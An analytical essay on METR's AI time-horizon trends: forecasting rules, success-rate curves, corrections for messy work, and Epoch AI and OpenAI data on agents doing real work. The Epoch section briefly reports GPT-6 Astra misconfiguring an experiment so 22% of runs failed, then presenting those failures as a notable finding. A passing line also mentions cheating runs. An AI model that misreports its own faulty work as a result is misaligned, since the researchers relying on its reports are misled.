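METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, and either condition can keep the strongest model off the chart. The series had no new entries for six months of 2026, although METR was testing frontier models during that time, mostly in ways that do not produce a horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its ability, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. A flat line through those months would have reflected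 METR's limited capacity and its shortage of hard tasks.

Models also exist for some time before they become public. METR dates its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 but published them on November 9 (METR, 2026), the day Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model. At the unbroken pace, time horizons would grow by about 0.4 doublings in those 47 days.

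A constant delay doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves every model by the same amount. A growing delay does. Suppose capability doubles every four months, but over one year the delay rises from 1.5 months to 6. The public series then advances by only 7.5 months' worth of progress in 12 months, and its doubling time appears to be

4 × 12 / 7.5 = 6.4 months

That is close to the slower trend, although nothing about AI progress has changed.

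A deliberate pause would have a larger effect. Nguyen and Fithian note that slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026, so a pause is plausible. If the leading companies kept training but released nothing for six months, the public horizon would double 1.5 times that year instead of three times, then jump when releases resumed. If they also stopped training, a flat public horizon would be accurate, but it would result from a decision rather than a technical limit. It would therefore be weak evidence about when AGI would have arrived without the pause, which is what many insiders are forecasting.

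These gaps are worse than randomly missing data. The most capable models are the most likely to exceed what the tasks can measure, and companies have the most reason to hold them back, so the public series is most likely to understate progress when progress is fast.

The same argument can become an excuse, because anyone who wants the trend to continue can say that a stronger model exists somewhere. Forecasters should therefore agree beforehand on what evidence of an unreleased model they will accept. Tests by outside evaluators are good evidence, as are benchmark scores that a company publishes with the model's training date, but rumours and executives' hints are not. If acceptable evidence shows that the leading models are missing from the measurements, forecasters should postpone the verdict, because evidence that a stronger model exists doesn't show how long its horizon is.

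### How long two trends take to separate

Even with perfect coverage, a slower trend takes time to become visible. If one trend doubles every T1 months and another every T2 months from the same starting point, the ratio between them after t months is

2^(t/T1 − t/T2)

| Months since the trends parted | 3.6 against 7 months | 4 against 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
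| 24 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

A single horizon estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so the ranges around the two trends overlap until the trends are a factor of four apart. That takes 15 months if the faster trend doubles every 3.6 months and 19 months if it doubles every 4 months. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, which spans a factor of 12, two years would not be enough.

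Studying the existing data more carefully can't shorten the wait. The four trajectories in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* differ by at most about 6 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, which is too little to choose between them. Epoch AI had a similar problem with WeirdML V2, where it found no acceleration but had too little earlier data to be likely to detect one.

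### A rule for calling a break

The natural dividing line is halfway between the two trends on a logarithmic scale. Over 12 months, a 4-month doubling time gives 3 doublings and a 7-month doubling time gives 1.71, so the line is at 2.36 doublings, or a doubling time of 5.1 months. If the time horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, the line is at 205 hours in November 2027.

Measurement error determines how often the line gives the wrong answer. If a measured horizon is within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, its error has a standard deviation of about 0.51 doublings. Growth is calculated from a starting and a final measurement, so if their errors are independent, the error in growth has a standard deviation of √(0.51² + 0.51²), or 0.72 doublings. After a year, each trend is 0.64 doublings from the line, and an error at least that large in the wrong direction occurs 19% of the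 time. Judging by one new model a year later would therefore produce a false alarm about one time in five if the trend is unbroken, and miss a break about as often if the doubling time has lengthened to seven months.

Measuring several new models gives a more reliable answer than measuring one. Suppose half the variance of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models equally, so it cancels when METR keeps the same tasks. This share is a guess. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, which suggests a higher share, but Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench show that particular tasks can favour one model over others, which suggests a lower one. The remaining error, which is separate for each model, then has a standard deviation of 0.36 doublings. If the average of three new models is compared with one starting model, the standard deviation of the measured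 growth falls to 0.42 doublings, and the chance of a wrong answer after a year falls to 6%.

| Date | 4-month trend | Dividing line | 7-month trend | Chance of error, one new model | Chance of error, three new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 113 h | 91 h | 72 h | 33% | 22% |
| November 2027 | 320 h | 205 h | 131 h | 19% | 6% |
| May 2028 | 910 h | 460 h | 240 h | 9% | 1% |
| November 2028 | 2,600 h | 1,050 h | 430 h | 4% | 0.1% |

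A workable rule is to call the trend broken when at least three frontier models from at least two companies average below the dividing line, a year or more after the starting measurement. Each model should be at or near the record when it comes out, and its time horizon should be compared with the line's value on that date. The average should be geometric because the errors are multiplicative. METR should have measured all the models on the same tasks as the starting model, within the range those tasks can measure, and the result should be the same however cheating runs are counted. If there is acceptable evidence that much stronger models remain unreleased, forecasters should wait before calling a break.

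Requiring models from two companies keeps a delay or a weak release at one of them from being mistaken for a break. The apparent slowdown in November 2025 would have failed this condition, because o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both came from OpenAI. They were also only seven months apart, which is too short. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 would not count either. Its doubling time of 5.5 months is on the slow side of the threshold, but it covers less than a year, uses only one model at each end and compares a TH1.1 measurement with a TH2 one.

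An early reading is sometimes right, so waiting for more data can delay a correct update. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt judged from that year's results so far that progress had probably sped up somewhat, and later measurements supported this. But a period of almost the same length in the same year, between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seemed to show a slowdown, and that reading was wrong. A change over such a short period justifies watching more closely but is not enough to announce a break in the trend.

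The 6% error rate applies only to a choice between doubling times of 4 and 7 months. If horizons double every 4.5 months, which still counts as an unbroken trend, the chance of a false alarm is 23% in November 2027, 13% by May 2028 and 7% by November 2028. In November 2027, the rule would miss a mild slowdown to 5 months per doubling slightly more than half the time. The error rates also assume a single test on a date fixed in advance. Applying the rule again after every release makes a false alarm more likely.

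A slowdown that begins partway through the year is the hardest to catch. If the doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 7 in May 2027, the expected horizon in November falls exactly on the dividing line, so the rule would miss the break half the time. If growth is measured from November 2026, the chance of missing the break is 22% in May 2028 and 6% in November 2028. Measuring from May 2027 instead would lower the chance to 6% by May 2028, but this requires METR to publish a measurement in May 2027 and later test new models on the same tasks.

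## Choosing the success rate

METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The March correction lowered the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The corrected 80% figure is derived from METR's noise analysis, in which a 9% increase brings that horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The model passed an 8-hour checkpoint comfortably at 50% but missed it by almost three doublings at 80%.

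Leaving out the success rate can also make two forecasts look far apart when they nearly agree. For the end of 2026, Cotra's January median was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, and the superforecasters' median was an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours. For most models, the 50% horizon is a little over five times the 80% horizon, so the superforecasters' median corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 18 hours, less than half a doubling below Cotra's.

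### How the slope of the curve sets the gap

Solving the logistic formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h(p) = h50 · ((1 − p) / p)^(0.693 / b)

For a model with slope b, the 80% horizon is 1.386/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the gap is 3.4 doublings, or a factor of 10, so its slope is 0.41. With a slope of 0.6, the gap would be only a factor of 5.

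Errors in the task lengths account for part of the gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons. Some tasks labelled as one hour take people four hours, so a model that fails them looks unreliable on one-hour work. Other tasks are shorter than their labels, and success on those makes the model look better at long work than it is. Both errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length. METR's noise correction therefore lowers the 50% horizon and slightly raises the 80% horizon, cutting the ratio between them from 10 to 6.

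Giving every model the same slope has a similar effect. It puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. In tests by Nguyen and Fithian, the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and METR's own comparison gave a similar result. A factor of about five is therefore a better guess at the usual gap than the factor of ten from Opus 4.6's own curve.

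The right definition of an 80% horizon is also disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Its reanalysis separates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from average success over all tasks of that length. The averaged curve is flatter because some short tasks are unusually hard for an AI and some long ones are unusually easy. The two curves differ little near 50%, but the gap grows at higher success rates. Someone giving an agent tasks of mixed difficulty needs the average.

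### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of how success falls with task length. In this model an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. A long task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. An agent that gets through one hour of work half the time gets through two hours a quarter of the time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

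p(t) = 2^(−t / h50)

The horizon at success rate p is h50 · log2(1/p), where h50 is the 50% horizon. The formula has no slope to estimate, so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. The table compares the 80% prediction with METR's measurements. tdko collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5, which come from the original tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant hazard | Measured ratio |
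|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 68 s | 5.7 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 10 |
| Mythos, early version | about 17 h | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 28 min | 5.5 |

The model's predictions are too optimistic for short tasks in all five cases, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, and too pessimistic for long tasks. For a 48-hour task, four times Opus 4.6's horizon, the model predicts 6% success, while the logistic curve predicts 30%.

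Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is the standard next step up from a constant hazard, and it adds a shape parameter κ:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / h50)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost to use, Hamilton found κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. If κ is between 0.6 and 0.9, the 50% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times the 80% horizon, a range that includes the ratio for every model in the table except Opus 4.6. METR's Weibull fit for that model implies a κ of about 0.5, or 0.66 after the noise correction.

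The hazard can decline with task length even if an agent's risk of failure stays constant within each attempt. The curve compares success on different tasks, and tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. If an agent always manages some kinds of task and never manages others, the long tasks it completes are mostly the kinds it is good at. Success will then fall more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts.

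### Extrapolating to 95% and 99%

Far above 80%, the answer depends mostly on which curve one chooses. The next table extends three curves for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 5 min | 3.5 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 19 s | 8 s |

The logistic and Weibull curves predicted unseen results about equally well in METR's comparison, and they give nearly the same horizon at 80%. By 99% they differ by more than a factor of two, and the constant-hazard figure is over thirty times the logistic one. These gaps are too large to treat the bottom row as a measurement. It mainly shows that an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% may be almost completely reliable only on trivial work.

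METR does not publish a 99% horizon, explaining that it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Broken tasks and small choices of method would also affect the result much more. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at some task length, METR would need about 300 independent tasks of that length with no failures, but TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. If the scoring program were faulty on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

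Some agents may also have no 99% horizon. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% on tasks of any length, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 trivial tasks. An agent with a ceiling of 98.5% would have no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon became. Giving it one would require removing occasional careless mistakes, which is a different problem from handling longer tasks.

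### Whether the horizons grow at the same rate

METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and expects higher success rates to show similar trends. The long-run data fit the claim about 50% and 80% well, since both horizons doubled 8.2 times from GPT-4 to Mythos.

Over shorter periods, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from 5.5 for GPT-5 to 10 for Opus 4.6, then returned to 5.5 for Mythos. Opus 4.6 set the 50% record by a wide margin, but when the LEAP survey opened in April the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so another model already led at that success rate. The noise correction explains much of Opus 4.6's high ratio, and the model's unusual strength on a few long optimisation tasks probably explains some of the rest.

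Mythos's ratio is weaker evidence against a widening gap than it looks. Its 80% horizon falls where TH1.1 has plenty of tasks, but its 50% horizon is beyond the reliable range, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, the ratio would be as high as Opus 4.6's. The results for the latest models are therefore consistent with METR's claim, but also with a widening gap.

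If the slope stays the same, choosing a higher success rate only delays the date. When the 50% horizon is 5.2 times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.4 doublings later, which is 9.5 months on the unbroken trend and almost 17 on the slower one. Kokotajlo, for example, requires a horizon of one work year at 80%. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every four months, the 50% horizon reaches a work year in October 2028, and the 80% horizon gets there nine months later, in July 2029.

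If the slope of the logistic curve flattens, horizons at different success rates grow at different speeds. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles three times in a year, which keeps it on the unbroken trend, while its ratio to the 80% horizon rises from 5.5 to 10, as it did between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon then doubles only 2.1 times, or once every 5.7 months, which puts it on the slow side of the dividing line. The 99% horizon on the same curve barely grows.

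*The Half-Life Tax* reports that larger models have a lower hazard overall, but that κ, and so the shape of the curve, does not vary with model size. This favours the fixed delay. The success of the shared slope also favours it, although the shared slope may do better only because METR has too few tasks to estimate separate slopes well. A fixed delay is the sensible default, provided that forecasters check it as longer tasks become available.

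### Which success rate suits which use

A 50% success rate can be good enough when failures are easy to spot and another attempt is cheap. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs k and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success costs (c + k)/p on average. Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, and the attempt and the check each cost the equivalent of one hour of that person's time. At a 50% success rate, each success costs 4 hours, half the cost of doing the work by hand. If the check takes 5 hours, each success costs 12 hours, which is more than doing the work by hand. With the same 5-hour check and an 80% success rate, each success costs 7.5 hours, slightly less than doing the work by hand.

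That calculation assumes each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The table assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the inconsistent third and that a checker recognises every success.

| Attempts per task | Independent attempts | GPT-5's mix of tasks |
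|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

For GPT-5's mix, the second attempt gives half the possible gain from retries, and the success rate never reaches 80%, however many attempts are allowed. Retries helped Opus 4.6 more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that it solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of over 8 hours at least sometimes, but only four reliably. With a perfect checker and enough attempts, its success rate on these tasks would therefore be 74%, but a user who had to trust the first answer could rely on it for only 21% of them.

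Retries also become expensive as tasks get longer. At four times the 50% horizon, an agent needs an average of 16 attempts per success under a constant hazard, or about five under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Each attempt takes longer too, so the agent's cost grows faster than the length of the task, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it. *The Half-Life Tax* bases its comparison of agents and people on this difference.

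When nobody checks the work, the success rate that matters depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the value of a success. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a success is worth V, and an unnoticed failure does harm L, the agent is worth using only if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, so p has to exceed L/(V + L). The break-even success rate is 50% when the harm from a failure equals the value of a success, 80% when the harm is four times as large, and 99% when it is 99 times as large. A rate near the bottom of this range is enough for an experimental program whose errors will be caught by a test suite, while a change to a payment system that goes live without review needs a rate near the top.

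For AGI forecasts, the 50% horizon is more relevant to how much AI speeds up research, since much of that work is code with tests and experiments with numerical scores. The 80% horizon is closer to what an Automated Coder needs, because a company without human engineers has fewer people to catch mistakes. Neither success rate is high enough for the LEAP definition of AGI, which covers professions where the harm from an unnoticed error can far exceed the value of the task.

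### A pair of thresholds for each checkpoint

Each checkpoint should name a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon has the longest record, and most insiders' forecasts use it. The LEAP questions and the AI Futures Project's requirements use the 80% horizon, which is also easier to measure for frontier models because it needs shorter tasks. The 80% figures below are one fifth of the 50% figures projected from November 2026.

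| Date | 50%, unbroken trend | 50%, slower trend | 80%, unbroken trend | 80%, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50 h | 46 h | 10 h | 9 h |
| End of 2027 | 400 h | 150 h | 80 h | 30 h |
| End of 2028 | 3,200 h | 490 h | 640 h | 98 h |

Extending Mythos's 80% horizon at four months per doubling gives slightly higher values, 12 hours at the end of 2026 and 96 hours at the end of 2027. With Opus 4.6's ratio of ten, the 80% thresholds would be half as long as in the table. The end of 2026 is too soon to tell the trends apart, so that checkpoint is mainly useful for measuring the ratio on the new, longer tasks. Forecasters should then use that ratio to judge the later checkpoints.

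If the frontier reaches 400 hours at 50% in December 2027 but only 40 hours at 80%, the curve has flattened. Forecasters should apply METR's noise correction before concluding that agents' reliability is lagging behind the length of tasks they can complete, because errors in the estimated length of long tasks produce the same pattern. The opposite result, 80 hours at 80% but well under 400 at 50%, would suggest that developers had improved agents' reliability faster than they had extended the length of tasks agents can complete.

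The 80% horizon adds information to the 50% horizon only if METR estimates a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, it is just the 50% horizon divided by a constant. In that case it is better to fix the task length and record the success rate, as Nguyen and Fithian do when they plot each model's chance of completing 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks. A suitable length for the end of 2027 is 80 hours, or two work weeks. With the shared slope, the unbroken trend predicts 80% success on such tasks and the slower trend predicts 63%. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error would take roughly 75 independent tasks of about that length, whereas TH1.1 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

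## Correcting for messy work and judgement

METR measures time horizons on tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Much paid work has neither, and agents do worse at it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to messier work.

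What matters most is whether the gap between the two kinds of work is changing. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy work is always one sixteenth of its benchmark horizon. It then reaches any given length four doublings late, which is 16 months on the unbroken trend, but it climbs just as steeply. A growing gap is different, because messy work then improves more slowly. If the benchmark horizon doubles every T months and the gap doubles every G months, the horizon on messy work doubles every

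1 / (1/T − 1/G) months

If T is 4 months and the gap doubles every 20 months, the time horizon on messy work doubles every 5 months. If the gap doubles every 8 months, the horizon on messy work also takes 8 months to double. If the gap doubles every 4 months, the horizon on messy work does not grow, even though the benchmark horizon does.

### METR's messiness ratings

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, tried to measure a task's messiness by counting how many of 16 features it has. These features are common in real work and rare in benchmarks. They include an environment that changes while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, limited resources, real-time coordination with others, and scoring rules not stated explicitly in the instructions. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper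 would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, doubling the length of a task near the 50% mark lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so one point of messiness has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer. A task that scores 9 for messiness is 5.8 points above METR's average. If the relationship held that far, the horizon on such tasks would be about a ninth of the measured one, and on tasks that score 15 it would be about an eightieth. Nobody has tested the relationship that far, and the models were from early 2025 or earlier. But the original paper's results make it plausible that the horizon on open-ended research is one or two orders of magnitude shorter than the measured one.

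METR also compared progress on the messier and cleaner halves of its tasks, separately for tasks shorter and longer than an hour. Success rates rose at similar speeds in both halves, and the messier half showed no plateau. This suggests that the performance gap between cleaner and messier work is constant. However, the messier half was still quite clean, and the comparison ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems has since raised benchmark scores faster than performance on other work, this comparison came too early to detect it.

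In another experiment in the paper, METR timed two groups on a small number of issues from its own code: the staff who maintained that code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which makes sense because an agent also starts without experience of the project. A "2-hour task" can therefore mean very different things depending on who made the estimate, which matters a great deal for data from inside AI companies.

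### Code that passes its tests

Automated scoring checks whether code passes tests, while a project's maintainers also consider whether they want to maintain the code. In August 2025, METR compared the two standards in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. None of the work METR reviewed by hand was ready to use, because the agent had left out tests or documentation or had written poor-quality code. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to make even the passing code acceptable, on tasks that took people a little over an hour in total.

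METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, whose title is its main finding. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and a pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written PRs and said whether they would accept them.

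Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which sets the human standard at 100%. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

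At the same slope of 0.6, 24 points near the middle of the curve equal about 1.6 doublings, so automatic scoring makes the horizon look about three times too long. The correction is modest, equal to six or seven months of progress on the unbroken trend. It may also be too large, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor whose code is rejected reads the comments and tries again.

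The maintainers' scores also improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. The study judged the same code by both standards, so this is direct evidence of a growing gap. METR considers the result only suggestive, because the estimate of how fast the gap is growing is much less certain than the estimate of its size.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks in which the agent has to decide what would be worth doing. These are harder to grade than code, which a maintainer can compare with a description of the problem. Kinniment and colleagues chose the tasks for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations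 useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The first result is a second-hand account of staff opinion, so it is safer to treat it as a poor rating than as an exact count of zero. Unlike the philosophy task, it also has no human comparison. Many evaluations that people propose are useless too, and without knowing how many human designs would have satisfied the same reviewers, we can't tell how far behind the models are. Neither task gives a time horizon, and both are too new to show whether models are catching up.

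Epoch AI has gone further towards testing whole pieces of real work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and the AI failed at every one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger collection of tasks that Epoch AI then built from its staff's regular work. The tasks fall into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to find the context it needs and use the same kinds of tools as an employee. Reviewers judge the result by the standards they would apply to a colleague, broken down into a list of requirements. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand over the task.

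The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Their work on every task would still have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Many of the errors were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style. As on METR's tasks, the models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

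Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. The two named in the title were the newest and had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six reached the standard of an employee.

A standard that every model fails is a poor measure of a trend, because a model that goes from meeting 30% of the requirements to meeting 90% still fails. The 65% average is more informative, but it doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier requirements, such as proposing a promising research direction, and missing the harder ones, such as turning that direction into an experiment someone could run.

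The collection also changes in a way that hides progress. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more and more of the work.

### What happens inside OpenAI

The richest data on real work come from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, explains the method. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded, and leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks in the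 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the method on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's figures for tasks that agents finished without any intervention. The last column below shows the predictions from a 40-hour benchmark horizon, using slopes from 0.41 to 0.6.

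| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 83 to 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 76 to 84% |

The agents thus improved a great deal in seven months and were still far below what METR's benchmark would lead one to expect.

Fitting a logistic curve to the success rates in the two bands gives rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the bands are 2.8 hours (√(2 × 4)) and 5.7 hours (√(4 × 8)), one doubling apart. Converting each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), makes the curve a straight line. October's rates of 46% and 35% become −0.16 and −0.62, so the log-odds fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length. They are zero at a 50% success rate, which the line reaches 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35, doublings below 2.8 hours, giving a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. At 80% the log-odds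 are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is another 1.386 / 0.46, or 3.0, doublings lower, at about 16 minutes.

The same steps for March give a steeper slope of 0.69, a 50% horizon of 0.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every 5 months, slightly slower than the unbroken trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

These estimates are rough, especially the 80% figures, which lie far below the shorter band and so depend on the slope. Each month's slope comes from only two success rates. METR's own data are too noisy to give each model a separate slope, and the same may well be true here. Using the average of the two slopes for both months changes the results.

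| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50%, one slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80%, one slope | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

If we assume one slope, the agents improved at least as fast on OpenAI's real work as on METR's benchmark. If we assume separate slopes, they improved more slowly, and barely at all at 80% success. We can't tell from four percentages which assumption is right.

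### How far the internal figures can be trusted

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success may not come entirely from greater ability. The effect could be large because success varies widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If staff delegated only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from a fifth to a half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report does show notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring.

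People who come to trust an agent also give it harder work, which pushes the figures down. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users outside OpenAI who gave its coding agent, Codex, at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but researchers may also have moved from tidy tasks to vague ones within the 4-to-8-hour band. It isn't clear which of the two effects is stronger.

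Counting only unassisted success is also a strict standard. A researcher who sees an agent take a wrong turn will usually correct it immediately, and the task then doesn't count as a success, even if the agent would have noticed the mistake itself. If interventions were still as common in October as in the first half of the year, an unassisted rate of 35% would mean that agents and researchers together completed over 70% of the longer tasks. This helps explain why agents with such short horizons can be so valuable. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

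The human times may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's bands rest on estimates of human effort, and if the estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, they aren't comparable with METR's times, which come from people new to the task. In METR's original paper, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A task in OpenAI's shorter band would then take a newcomer 14 to 51 hours. A benchmark horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 predict 45 to 71% success on the shorter band and 31 to 57% on the longer one. The actual rates, 46% and 35%, fall near the bottom of these ranges.

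So missing context could account for almost the whole gap, although the ratio of 5 to 18 comes from only a few issues in one organisation's code. Missing context would be a reason to expect a constant gap only if agents continue to have as little context as they do now. An agent that could learn a company's code and habits over several months would close part of the gap without getting any better at METR's tasks.

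OpenAI's data also leave out much of the work that most needs judgement, because staff seldom delegate it to agents. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output in August, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The time horizon for all of the company's research would therefore be shorter than the horizon for the tasks its researchers delegate.

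### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these data, along with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the company's document describing the model), to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Naam compares 80% horizons inside the two companies with those implied by three benchmark-based estimates. Two of the estimates convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, and the third is the curve in *AI 2027*.

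| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the multiples in the last row gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two-band calculation with separate slopes. The gap is less likely to be an artifact of OpenAI's classifier, since two companies with different staff and models have such similar numbers.

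The multiples in the first row are the credible ones. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, not far from the 8 hours implied by METR's November result, a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra, after dividing by the usual factor of five. The frontier estimate of 26.7 hours is more than three times those 8 hours, even though it refers to a date almost three months earlier. Much of the gap between the multiples of 33 and 133 therefore seems to come from the conversion, or from models that the two companies' staff were not using, rather than from messy work.

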